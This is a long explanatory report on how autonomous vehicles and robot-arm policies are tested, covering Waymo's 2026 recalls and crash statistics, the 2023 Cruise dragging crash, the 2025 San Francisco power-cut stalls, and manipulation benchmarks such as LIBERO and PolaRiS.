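Waymo found the first known case, from 22 September, through its own monitoring. Police issued 12 citations before the company finished installing the repair. But on 12 January 2026 another Waymo car passed a bus in Austin while students were boarding, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. In November 2026 NHTSA began to examine whether the repair had failed, because most of the violations had happened after Waymo reported installing it. The later violations may have other causes, but the danger to a child crossing in front of the bus is the same.

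The flood recall followed an event on 20 April 2026. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo wrote that an empty car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove into it. Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026) reports that the flood washed a car off the road. Waymo first narrowed the operational design domain, using weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads that might flood. This works only if the company knows in time which roads are at risk. In May it had to pause service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets. By October, it said it had fixed the problem.

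The last failure in the table did cause a crash. On 8 May 2026 an officer directing traffic by hand signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it did. Cross-traffic then briefly hid the officer. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and hit a vehicle emerging from behind a large obstruction, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*. A human driver would normally remember the signal and wait for another.

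In the bus and officer cases, the car stopped at first, and in the flood case it slowed down. Each time, the software then let it continue, as though the reason for stopping were one consideration among several. A flashing school bus and a closed lane are hard constraints, which the car should not violate to keep traffic moving or avoid a lesser hazard. Tests of object recognition alone would miss this kind of error.

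### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's crash statistics are very good. The company claims 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers over its driverless miles, and 82% fewer crashes with any injury. It calculates the reduction as

reduction = 1 − (Waymo crashes per million miles) / (human crashes per million miles)

For example, if human drivers had four injury crashes per million miles where Waymo operates, an 82% reduction would mean Waymo had 0.72.

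Waymo has to report its crashes to the federal government, so its crash count is fairly reliable. The human crash rate is harder to estimate because drivers do not report every minor crash to the police and some streets are more dangerous than others. In a 2025 study covering 56.7 million miles, Waymo's researchers took police-reported crashes from the same areas, adjusted for unreported injury crashes and gave more weight to the places where Waymo drives most. They counted crashes regardless of fault. Their human benchmark covered surface streets, not freeways.

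An error in the estimated human crash rate is unlikely to explain the whole difference. If the true rate were only half of Waymo's estimate, Waymo's rate would still be 90% lower for serious-injury crashes and 64% lower for all injury crashes. Waymo chose the method and did the calculations, but outside analysis of federal data also suggests improvement. The Los Angeles Times, in *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*, found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling, although its crashes in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as it put more cars on the road.

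Waymo's cars have driven close to the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation for fatal crashes, but they did so with many versions of the software and mostly before the company offered freeway rides. Federal agencies are also still investigating a January 2026 crash in which a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica.

### Few crashes, repeated violations

The 11 closed-lane incidents of October and November did not raise Waymo's crash rate, because none involved a collision. If one car had seriously injured a construction worker, that crash would have added less than 0.004 per million miles to the rate over 270 million miles. A crash rate per mile mostly reflects ordinary driving. Alcohol and phones don't affect Waymo's cars, so the cars may avoid many crashes that people would have had and still make mistakes in a few situations that people handle easily.

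A better measure for closed lanes would be the share of closures that the cars enter. In May, Waymo said its vehicles passed through construction zones more than 10,000 times a day, according to FOX Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*. At that rate, they would have passed through 400,000 zones in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November, and 11 incidents would be about one in 36,000. But most of those zones were probably on city streets. If 1% were closed freeway lanes, the cars would have met 4,000 and entered about one in 360. Outsiders can't calculate the real rate unless Waymo publishes the number of closures its cars met.

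The failures also came in clusters. Five cars entered closures on 19 April, seven on 18 May and three on 5 November. All the cars run much the same software, so if one misreads an arrangement of cones, the next is likely to misread it too. Human drivers make mistakes more independently, and one who sees another car go the wrong way may take it as a warning. A common-mode failure like this can send several cars through the same road crew's work site in one night.

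Driving into a closed lane also endangers road workers, who rely on drivers obeying the closure. Fewer crashes at city junctions benefit passengers and other road users but do not make those workers safer. The DMV had good reason to restrict freeway driving while allowing the cars to continue on surface streets, where the crash data are strongest.

### Criticism and Waymo's reply

Some officials had doubts before the launch. California state senator Dave Cortese accused Waymo of taking a "tremendous risk" by trying to grow quickly with little local control. In CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025), Robert Sumwalt, a former chair of the National Transportation Safety Board, argued that driverless cars should meet a higher standard than human drivers and that companies must introduce them properly before they become widespread.

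In June 2026 a CNN analysis found hundreds of incidents in which robotaxis allegedly made dangerous manoeuvres, such as running red lights, driving into oncoming traffic or ignoring emergency road closures. Scripps News' *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* reports Waymo's reply that these were largely isolated incidents and that the overwhelming majority of rides are smooth. After the November recalls, Waymo described recall filings as standard steps in refining its technology, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*.

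Waymo's reply partly answers the CNN figures. At more than half a million trips a week, even a very safe service would produce hundreds of alarming videos and complaints, so counting them is of little use for measuring risk without the number of trips. The closed-lane and school bus violations are harder to dismiss because they follow a pattern, Waymo itself classified them as safety defects, and more of them occurred after the company installed a repair. Co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana called an early school bus violation an "edge case", a rare situation at the limits of what a system can handle. Waymo's fleet is large enough to encounter every day a situation that a single driver encounters once a year.

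### California's 50,000 test miles

California adopted new rules for autonomous vehicles on 28 April 2026, between the Phoenix incidents and those in the Bay Area. A company must test with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply to offer a commercial service. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) sets a minimum of 50,000 test miles in each phase for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones.

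By the rule of three, a company that drives 50,000 miles without a failure has shown only that the failure rate is probably below

3 / 50,000 = 1 per 16,700 miles

If each of Waymo's 4,488 cars drove 100 miles a day, a failure rate at that limit would mean about 27 failures a day across the fleet. At that pace, the fleet would complete the required 50,000 miles in less than three hours. Showing that the cars match the injury rate of human drivers would take 3.9 million miles without an injury, about 78 times the required minimum. For heavy vehicles, 500,000 miles without a failure put the upper bound on the failure rate at one per 167,000 miles.

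The minimum therefore cannot establish that a service is safe. It does keep a company from moving to the next phase with almost no road experience, and it exposes systems that fail often. A system that fails once every 5,000 miles on average would have about a one in 22,000 chance of completing 50,000 miles without a failure. The rules also require a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the hardware, software and operations are safe. In it, the company has to address rare events such as a closed freeway lane, which its test cars may rarely encounter.

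Once the cars are in service, the rules require companies to report system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking, and allow police to issue a notice when a driverless car commits a moving violation. The DMV can also restrict a fleet's size or speed, or where and in what weather it operates, without withdrawing the whole permit. Its freeway order was one such restriction.

The DMV's conditions for lifting the ban concern how the cars respond to particular situations, so they are easier to test than a failure rate per mile. If Waymo ran its final software through 3,000 independent closures without entering one, the rule of three would put the failure rate below one in 1,000 for closures of that kind. The test closures would have to include ramp signs, gaps between cones and police traffic breaks, in proportions similar to real freeways.

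## Vehicles: fallback behaviour in the Cruise crash and the San Francisco power cut

A driverless car has nobody at the wheel to take over when a sensor fails, another vehicle hits it or the software cannot interpret the road, so it needs a fallback. The fallback should bring the car to a state that engineers call a minimal risk condition. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that the risk in this state need not be minimal, despite the name. The industry standard defines it as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash.

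Tests tend to treat a fallback stop as a safe ending because they mainly measure collisions. NAVSIM and Bench2Drive's comfort score both give credit to a car that doesn't move. Crash statistics also leave out cases where a stationary car delays an ambulance without touching it. In San Francisco, a Cruise car moved after a crash in 2023 when it should have stayed put, and many Waymo cars wrongly remained stopped during the 2025 power cut.

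### How a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian

On the evening of 2 October 2023, an empty robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, waited at a red light next to a Nissan with a human driver. The light turned green and both cars set off. A woman then entered the crosswalk on the far side of the intersection against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane but had to stop in the Nissan's lane because of oncoming traffic. The Nissan hit her and threw her in front of the robotaxi.

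Cruise commissioned a legal investigation from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical one from the engineering firm Exponent. It published both reports, with parts of Exponent's blacked out (Cruise, 2024). The table lists the main events, timed from the robotaxi's first contact with the woman.

| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman enters the crosswalk; the robotaxi is moving at about 5.5 mph |
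| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane; it has reached about 13.5 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at about 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi's software orders braking and steering |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | It stops, with the woman underneath |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over |
| 5.8 | Mismatched wheel readings trigger another stop |
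| 8.8 | It comes to rest |

The software had tracked the woman since before she reached the crosswalk. It predicted that she would be out of the way in time, so the robotaxi more than doubled its speed while she was crossing in front of it. Almost two seconds before the Nissan hit her, the software's predicted paths for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision, but the software only checked whether either would enter the robotaxi's path.

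After the Nissan hit her, the software tracked her only intermittently. It eventually braked for an unidentified object, which it treated as a possible person. Braking the instant she landed in the lane would have barely avoided contact, but the software gave the command half a second later. Exponent concluded that a human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman puts more weight on the earlier acceleration, because a slower car would have had more time to react. Both agree that an attentive driver who had just hit something would have found out what it was before driving on.

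### Why the robotaxi pulled over

After a collision, Cruise's software chose between staying put and pulling over based on what the car had hit, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. In this crash, the software got the location of the impact wrong. It also failed to identify the woman, but that did not affect the choice, because it treated every object other than a vehicle as a person.

The software located an impact from the object's tracked position just before contact. It relied on lidars, sensors that measure distance with laser pulses, but at such close range most of the woman's body was outside their view. They detected only her raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The software therefore recorded a side impact and ordered the car to stop in the outermost lane. If it had recorded a frontal impact, the car would have made an emergency stop and stayed there.

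The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map had the edge of that lane wrong, so the software rejected the position. After being stationary for a twentieth of a second, the car drove forward to find another. Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, notes that the car had also sent a request to Cruise's remote staff in Arizona but did not wait for a reply. It was already pulling over by the time the staff connected.

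The car dragged the woman about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. A side camera showed her legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never identified them. A separate fallback for mechanical and computer faults ended the manoeuvre. Cruise's cars pulled over for moderate faults, slowed down and avoided places such as intersections for more serious ones, and stopped quickly in their lane for the worst. The woman's body held the car back and made a wheel spin, and the software treated the mismatched wheel readings as a fault. Without that response the car might have continued for up to 100 feet.

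### The wrong assumption and a test for it

The pull-over logic relied on the software correctly locating a person after the car hit them. Location estimates are least reliable just after a collision, because the person is too close for some sensors and the impact may have moved them. Koopman recommends that a car not move until the position of everyone nearby is clear, including anyone who may be underneath it.

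A fairly simple test could have exposed the problem. Engineers could lay a crash dummy in the road, let the car hit it at 19 mph and keep recording after the car stops. They would repeat this with the dummy in different positions, with tracking interrupted and with errors in the map. The car would pass only if it stayed still until a person had checked the scene. The dragging began almost two seconds after contact, so a collision-avoidance test that ended at the impact, or at the first stop, would have missed it.

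A person may be lying in front of a car because they tripped, fainted or fell off a bicycle, so the test does not require anyone to imagine a Nissan throwing a pedestrian into the next lane. Cruise employees called that crash scenario "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical".

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) describes how the company looked for similar situations after the crash, using a three-week review of past driving data and extensive simulations. Cruise found that the fault could occur when a pedestrian was low on the ground in the car's path, and estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven just over 5 million miles in total. The chance of at least one such collision in 5 million miles is about 39% at the higher rate and about 5% at the lower. Cruise could therefore easily have driven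 that far without discovering the problem, but a staged test could have revealed it in an afternoon.

The updated software would have kept the car stationary, according to the recall report. California had already suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, accusing the company of not disclosing the dragging. NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, closed its own inquiry in January 2025, noting in its *ODI Resume* (2025) that Cruise had ceased operations.

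Koopman suspects that complaints about stalled robotaxis had encouraged Cruise to make its cars clear the lane quickly, although the published reports do not confirm this. He recommends that a car wait briefly for remote staff after a collision, even if it blocks traffic. This is good advice for a single crash, but it depends on a staff member being free to respond.

### The power cut of 20 December 2025

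A fire at an electrical substation caused a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. The outage began at 1:09 pm and peaked two hours later, when about 130,000 customers had no electricity, according to Smart Cities Dive. Traffic lights went dark across roughly a third of the city.

Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also sends remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed. The staff send advice but do not steer the car, which normally then continues by itself. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* says that the fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog. Cars waited in intersections and traffic lanes with their hazard lights flashing.

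San Francisco's transportation authority (SFCTA) reports that over 1,500 Waymo cars stalled and that people had to retrieve cars manually at least 63 times. At least three cars hindered emergency services. An ambulance lost 40 minutes, and stalled cars blocked firefighters responding to two fires, including the one at the substation. According to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), Waymo had only about 1,000 robotaxis in the city, so the figure of 1,500 may count stops rather than cars. If so, cars stalled about once for every five of the 7,000 signals they crossed, which makes the 7,000 crossings less impressive.

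At 5:46 pm, Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana that a car was blocking a fire truck on its way to a fire. Waymo paused its service at 6 pm, almost five hours after the power cut began. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) describes five such messages from the mayor in three hours.

### A queue calculation

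A power cut can overwhelm remote staff even if every car works as designed. Waymo declined to tell city officials how many remote operators it has per car, so the numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose a company has 800 cars on the road and 10 remote staff. Each request takes one minute to answer, so the team can handle 10 × 60 = 600 requests an hour. On a normal day each car sends one request every four hours, for a total of 200 an hour. The requests come at scattered times, and about a third of the staff are busy at any moment.

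Then the traffic lights fail, and each moving car needs help every 10 minutes, or six times an hour. If all 800 cars kept moving, they would send 4,800 requests an hour, eight times what the team can answer. But a car waiting for an answer sends no new request. The queue therefore stops growing once so few cars are moving that the team can keep up with them. If M is the number of moving cars,

6 × M = 600, so M = 100

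The other 700 cars are standing still. Since the team answers 600 requests an hour, each stop lasts

700 / 600 = 1.17 hours, or 70 minutes

About 440 cars have stopped in the streets after 10 minutes. The next table compares ways of dealing with the same power cut.

| Situation (invented numbers) | Cars moving | Cars stopped | Length of each stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal day, 10 staff | 797 | 3 | 1 minute |
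| Power cut, 10 staff | 100 | 700 | 70 minutes |
| Power cut, 20 staff | 200 | 600 | 30 minutes |
| Power cut, 10 staff, one tenth as many requests | about 790 | about 10 | just over 1 minute |

Doubling the team still leaves three quarters of the fleet stationary. Reducing the number of requests works much better, but cars then cross more dark intersections without a human check, which could cause crashes if the software misjudges when it needs help.

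This is a common-mode failure, because one power cut makes hundreds of cars need the same few people at once. Computer services can fail in a similar way. While Amazon's cloud was recovering from an outage in October 2025, requests overloaded parts of it.

Delays on real streets can be longer than in the example, which assumes that a car can leave as soon as it gets an answer. Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, observed in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some stalled robotaxis were blocking others. Staff may need to free the car at the front of a jam first, but a system that handles each request separately may not identify that car. Smith also warned that poor methods for sorting and assigning requests can cause longer delays than the staff shortage alone would.

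### Waymo's explanation and the criticism

Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation requests out of caution when its service was small, and that they had worked in smaller power cuts. It promised software that would give cars information about an outage so they could cross dark intersections more decisively. At a city hearing in March 2026, it also described better training for its emergency hotline staff and a system for handling the most urgent problems first. It would not say how long its cars had obstructed traffic, or when it would have enough capacity to respond faster.

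The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates paid robotaxi rides, questioned Waymo in January. A Waymo representative acknowledged a "small number of instances" in which stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Commission staff later asked for Waymo's procedures for keeping riders safe during disruptions, and Waymo supplied more information in May, according to CPUC (2026).

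Some experts initially suspected that the power cut had disrupted mobile networks and disconnected the cars from remote staff. Waymo mentions only the backlog in its account. Lost communications would be a different common-mode failure, and extra staff would not help with it.

Koopman argued that regulators should now demand proof that robotaxi companies can cope with an earthquake, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). An earthquake could cut the power, damage roads and disable phone networks at the same time, so failing in a power cut is a bad sign. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, called for rules requiring backup remote operations. She said the power cut was not an edge case, because California often loses power.

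Smith objects to the standard's definition of a fallback. He wants it to set a minimum level of safety for a minimal risk condition, so that a car cannot meet it by stopping just anywhere. Under the standard, a level 4 car can handle its own fallback, while a level 3 car may depend on a person to take over. Smith argues that level 3 may be the more accurate label for a car that simply pauses in a live traffic lane where a human driver would not. A company claiming level 4 would then have to show in testing that its cars can get to an acceptable place without waiting for help.

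### Later disruptions

Events in 2026 suggest Waymo reacts sooner to some disruptions, but do not show that it has solved the problem. In July, a power cut affected nearly 7,000 San Francisco customers, and Waymo paused its service for an hour, according to PULSE's *Waymo says San Francisco service has resumed after one-hour pause* (2026). That outage was about a twentieth the size of December's, so it is weak evidence of whether remote staff could handle another large surge.

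On 4 July, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in traffic after a fireworks display. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that some ran out of battery power and needed towing. Waymo had prepared by reducing service near the waterfront and sending a representative to the city's emergency centre. Lautier's *Des robotaxis Waymo à court de batterie bloquent San Francisco* says the stalled cars also trapped city shuttle buses. The cause differed from December's, but again a single event immobilised many cars on the same streets.

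Lurie then asked the state to require that robotaxi companies be able to move stuck cars immediately, change routes and service areas in real time, share data on stuck cars with the city, and prove that they can manage large crowds. Moving stuck cars immediately would have helped in both December and July, whatever had caused them to stop.

During a storm on 18 November 2026, Waymo cars got stuck on flooded San Francisco streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Waymo had already reduced its fleet because of the forecast, and it paused service at around 11 am (The Machine Record, *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*). Having fewer cars on the road probably limited the disruption. But Waymo couldn't reduce its fleet ahead of an earthquake, which can't be forecast, and the cars already on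 the road would still have to find somewhere safe to stop.

### Testing a whole fleet

Testing one car at a time cannot reveal this kind of overload. In the invented example, a single car at a dark signal would get an answer from staff within a minute and pass the test. Passing the same test thousands of times would show only that the car copes when staff are free. In the power cut, each request makes the next car wait longer, so the cars' results are not independent.

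A fleet test would have to include the remote staff, the communication network and the streets as well as the cars. Engineers could simulate the whole fleet in a city where a third of the traffic signals fail at once, using response times measured from staff working under pressure. The simulated cars should be able to block one another. Engineers would then turn off more signals, slow the network and finally disconnect it, to find the point at which the fleet can no longer clear the streets.

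The score should include the number of cars standing in traffic lanes, the longest wait and the delay to an ambulance crossing the area. An average over all cars would hide a single car stopped in front of a fire station. The test should continue until every car has resumed its trip or parked safely, because the December gridlock would pass a simulation that ends when the cars stop.

Some parts of the testing need real people, and Koopman has suggested mock disaster drills at Waymo's test sites with city officials taking part. A drill could show whether firefighters can move a stalled car without help and whether they can reach the hotline, which city officials said had taken almost an hour in one case. Companies could run these drills with a few dozen cars and simulate larger numbers, provided they check the simulated answer times against those measured in the drills.

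## Robots: standard manipulation tests, changed conditions and factory work

Factories also have only a few people free to help a stuck machine, such as a robot arm that has dropped a part. Researchers usually test the software for these arms by counting completed tasks in simulation, and scores on the most popular test are now close to perfect. The same software often fails when someone moves a camera or an object. But some newer simulators predict quite accurately which programs will do best on real robots.

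### From camera images to arm movements

A traditional industrial robot repeats movements an engineer has programmed, so every part has to arrive in the same place. A vision-language-action (VLA) model is more flexible because it produces arm movements from camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the stove".

Most VLA models combine two networks. A vision-language model, already trained on large amounts of images and text, interprets the scene and the instruction. An action head then turns that interpretation into a short series of movements. The robot carries out some or all of them, takes new images and repeats the process. Developers usually train the model on demonstrations, which are recordings of a robot doing the task correctly, often under a person's control. Roboticists call any program that chooses a robot's actions a policy.

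### The LIBERO benchmark

LIBERO, published in 2023, is a set of 130 simulated tasks for a single robot arm. Most researchers report results on 40 of them, divided into four suites called Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. Each task comes with about 50 demonstrations for training. The usual test is 50 attempts per task, or 2,000 in total.

Scores on LIBERO have almost reached the maximum. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey, lists results from 97.1% to 98.6% for four recent models. A score of about 97.5% on 2,000 attempts has a standard error of 0.35 percentage points, so chance could explain many of the differences between leading models. The survey adds that some models reach these scores without earlier training on robot data, so LIBERO can no longer show whether such training helps.

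LIBERO's test tasks are also the same as its training tasks. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that the instruction, objects, scene and goal stay the same, and only the objects' starting positions differ, by amounts too small to see. A model can therefore score well without being able to handle a new situation.

### Moving the camera, the arm and the objects

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) kept LIBERO's tasks but changed the conditions in seven ways. It moved the external camera, started the arm in a different pose, reworded the instruction, changed the lighting, changed the background, added noise to the images, and moved objects or added distracting ones. The first three rows of the table come from its tests of ten models. *RoboSeed* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) evaluated ABot-M0 in October 2026, and *ΔWAM* (2026) introduces the model in the last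 row.

| Model | Standard LIBERO | Camera moved | Arm starts in a different pose | Instruction reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 59.7% | 37.2% | 81.5% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 15.8% | 6.6% | 61.0% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 4.3% | 50.3% | 71.8% |
| ABot-M0 | 96.75% | 65.67% | 60.77% | 83.86% |
| ΔWAM | 98.2% | 60.9% | 96.2% | 91.2% |

The 2025 models had the most trouble with a moved camera or a new starting pose. A second camera on the robot's wrist helped, because it moves with the arm and keeps a close view of the object. When the external camera was moved, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 59.7% of attempts, compared with 16.8% for a version without the wrist camera.

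Rewording the instruction lowered success rates less, partly because some models hardly used it. When Fei and colleagues deleted the instruction, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on the Object suite. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the models still tended to go for the original object.

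Some of the changes in LIBERO-PRO require the arm to move differently, because Zhou and colleagues put objects in new positions or gave the robot a new task in a familiar scene. Under these changes, the success rates of OpenVLA and π0 fell from over 90% to 0%. The newer π0.5 still succeeded 38% of the time on the Goal suite when objects moved, but came close to zero on new tasks. In one test the researchers removed a bottle of salad dressing, and the arm still reached for the place where it usually stood. When they replaced the instruction with "xxx", the arm moved in nearly the same way as before.

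### Newer results

ABot-M0 performs much better under these changes than most of the 2025 models. Ma and colleagues trained it on LIBERO, where it succeeded in 1,935 of 2,000 attempts, or 96.75%. Without further training, it completed 8,027 of the 10,030 variants in LIBERO-Plus, or 80.03%. Its failure rate was still about six times as high as on the standard test.

New lighting and backgrounds barely affected the success rate, which stayed at about 94% to 95%, while new starting poses lowered it to 60.77% and new camera positions to 65.67%. Ma and colleagues caution that the categories differ in difficulty, so one cannot tell from the numbers why the model fails. They also ran each variant only once, so they did not measure consistency.

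Other models have different weaknesses. ΔWAM completed 87.8% of the LIBERO-Plus tasks overall and handled new starting poses very well, but with a moved camera it was 14.9 points behind the best competitor. The model in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) dropped from 88.6% to 9.8% when the camera moved. A factory where, for example, forklifts often knock the camera stand therefore needs the result for moved cameras more than the overall score.

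Progress on LIBERO-PRO has been slower. *APT* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, June 2026) reported that π0.5 averaged 11% across tests with moved objects and new tasks, while the paper's own best model averaged 27%.

In *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) started with a different kind of model, a general-purpose one that reasons in text before each movement, and trained it by trial and error in simulation, without demonstrations. Given a new task in a familiar scene, it succeeded in 57.4% of attempts, compared with 0.75% for π0.5. It scored only 74.4% on standard LIBERO, so a buyer who relied on that benchmark would have rejected the model that adapts better to new tasks.

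After training the model further in a second simulator, Tang and colleagues also tested it on a real two-armed robot it had never controlled. It succeeded in 18 of 30 trials (60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 42% to 75%), whereas the model they started from failed every time. The result shows that skills learned in simulation can transfer to a real robot, though the success rate was far too low for factory use.

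### How well a program can do by copying

Grachev, LaRocque and Moured (2026), in *How Much of Your VLA is kNN*, measured how much of LIBERO a program can solve by reusing demonstrations. They stored about 137,000 moments from 1,693 demonstrations, each with its camera images, the arm's position, the instruction and the movements that followed. At each step of a test, their program finds the 13 stored moments most similar to the present one, taking at most one from each demonstration. It then averages the movements that followed them:

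next movement = w(1) × a(1) + w(2) × a(2) + … + w(13) × a(13)

Here a(i) is the recorded movement after the i-th match. The weights w(i) add up to 1 and are larger for closer matches. The program uses existing networks to compare images and instructions, but it was not trained to control a robot.

The model succeeded in 91.7% of attempts on LIBERO, a higher rate than three of the nine VLA models in the same study. On a sample of 420 LIBERO-Plus variants, it reached 82.4% and beat seven of the nine. When the researchers made it ignore the instruction, it still scored 99.6% on the Object suite, where the images alone identify the task, but its score fell to 8.8% on the Goal suite. This supports Fei and colleagues' finding that a model can do well on parts of LIBERO without using language.

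The VLA models also stayed close to their training data. Grachev and colleagues measured how closely the movements of eight models matched the nearest training demonstration. For all eight, the match was typically closer than it was for demonstrations left out of the comparison set.

These results suggest that much of the success on LIBERO comes from memorised movements, but they do not prove that any particular model works this way. A model that had learned the task in a more general way would also move much like the demonstrations when the scene is nearly identical. Failures with a moved camera are not clear evidence of memorisation either, because a model trained with one camera position may estimate distances wrongly from another.

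LIBERO-Plus cannot establish whether a model has memorised positions, because old movements still work in most of its variants, which is why the copying program does so well there. The arm that reached for a missing bottle is stronger evidence of memorisation. But a model that fails every new task may have had the necessary skill and lost it during training on LIBERO's narrow set of tasks.

### Measuring whether simulation predicts reality

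A simulator can be useful even if its success rates are wrong, as long as it puts policies in the right order. Jain, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PolaRiS*, use two measures of agreement between simulated and real results. The Pearson correlation, r, measures how closely the points lie to a straight line when each policy's real result is plotted against its simulated one. If R(i) is the real success rate of policy i, S(i) its simulated rate, and R̄ and S̄ are the averages,

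r = Σ (R(i) − R̄)(S(i) − S̄) / √( Σ (R(i) − R̄)² × Σ (S(i) − S̄)² )

An r of 1 means that the points lie exactly on an upward-sloping line. Unlike the rank correlation used for the driving benchmarks, which depends only on the order of the systems, r also depends on the sizes of the gaps between them.

The other measure, the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), shows how serious the ranking mistakes are. Each policy's value is the largest difference in real success rate between it and any policy that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it, or zero if there are none. MMRV is the average of these values over all policies.

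Suppose a factory compares three policies and gets these invented results:

| Policy | Simulated success | Real success |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 20% |
| B | 80% | 40% |
| C | 95% | 70% |

The order is right, so MMRV is 0. The averages are 78.3% in simulation and 43.3% in reality, and the formula gives

r = 866.7 / √(1,266.7 × 616.7) = 0.98

Both measures are excellent, but every simulated success rate is 25 to 40 percentage points too high. A factory that requires 90% success would accept policy C based on the simulation, then find that it fails three times in ten.

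If the simulator had swapped the scores of B and C, each would have a violation of 30 points, the real difference between them. MMRV would be (0 + 30 + 30)/3 = 20 points. If the real difference were only 2 points, the same swap would give an MMRV of 1.3 points, because choosing the wrong one would hardly matter.

A high r also makes it possible to correct the simulated rates. The best-fitting line through the three policies is

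real rate = 1.41 × simulated rate − 66.8

A fourth policy that scores 85% in simulation should therefore succeed in about 53% of real attempts. The factory can calculate this line only after testing several policies on real robots, and the line may not apply to a very different policy or task.

### RoboArena's tests on real robots

To check a simulator, researchers need reliable results from real robots. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) collected them at seven universities that all use the same equipment: a robot arm with a gripper, a wrist camera and external cameras. Setting up identical scenes at seven sites would be very difficult, so each evaluator chose the scene and the task.

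A central server picks two policies at random and hides their identities from the evaluator. The evaluator arranges some objects, writes an instruction, runs one policy, restores the scene as closely as possible and runs the other. The evaluator then gives each policy a progress score from 0 to 100, states which did better and explains why.

A statistical model combines these preferences into a ranking. In its simplest form, each policy has an ability θ, and the chance that A beats B is

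P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ(A) − θ(B))))

Two policies of equal ability each have a 50% chance of winning a comparison, and a difference of 1 raises the better policy's chance to 73%. Atreya and colleagues added terms for task difficulty, because when two policies both fail at an impossible task, the result doesn't show which is better.

In the first study, evaluators made 612 paired comparisons among seven policies. To check the resulting ranking, they also ran the other five policies on every task, for a total of 4,284 attempts. The ranking from paired comparisons agreed better with these full results than a conventional test of 17 fixed tasks did, and about 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking.

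RoboArena covers only one type of robot. Its evaluators also choose their own scenes, which makes it hard to measure the effect of a single change, such as a moved camera. LIBERO-Plus and LIBERO-PRO isolate such changes better, but only in simulation.

### Simulators built to match real scenes

PolaRiS turns a real scene into a simulated one. A person films the room for a few minutes, and software reconstructs it from many small coloured discs, so that the room looks realistic from any angle. Another program creates 3D models of the objects from photographs, and a physics simulator calculates how they move. Each new scene takes less than 20 minutes of a person's time.

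Jain and colleagues built simulated copies of six real scenes and tested four policies 50 times in each copy and 20 times in each real scene. The correlation between simulated and real results averaged 0.9. Four policies are few for a correlation, but the lowest in any scene was 0.81. PolaRiS scores also had a correlation of 0.98 with RoboArena scores.

LIBERO did much worse in the same study. Nearly all the policies scored between 90% and 95% on it, although their real-world performance ranged from poor to good. Jain and colleagues had given LIBERO about ten times as much computing as PolaRiS, so a lack of computing does not explain the difference.

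The agreement depended on briefly training the policies on about 350 simulated demonstrations from other scenes, to get them used to simulated images. Without this training, the correlation was too low for an accurate ranking, and too much of it also reduced the correlation. PolaRiS does not cover soft objects or complicated contact, and Jain and colleagues do not regard it as a full replacement for real tests.

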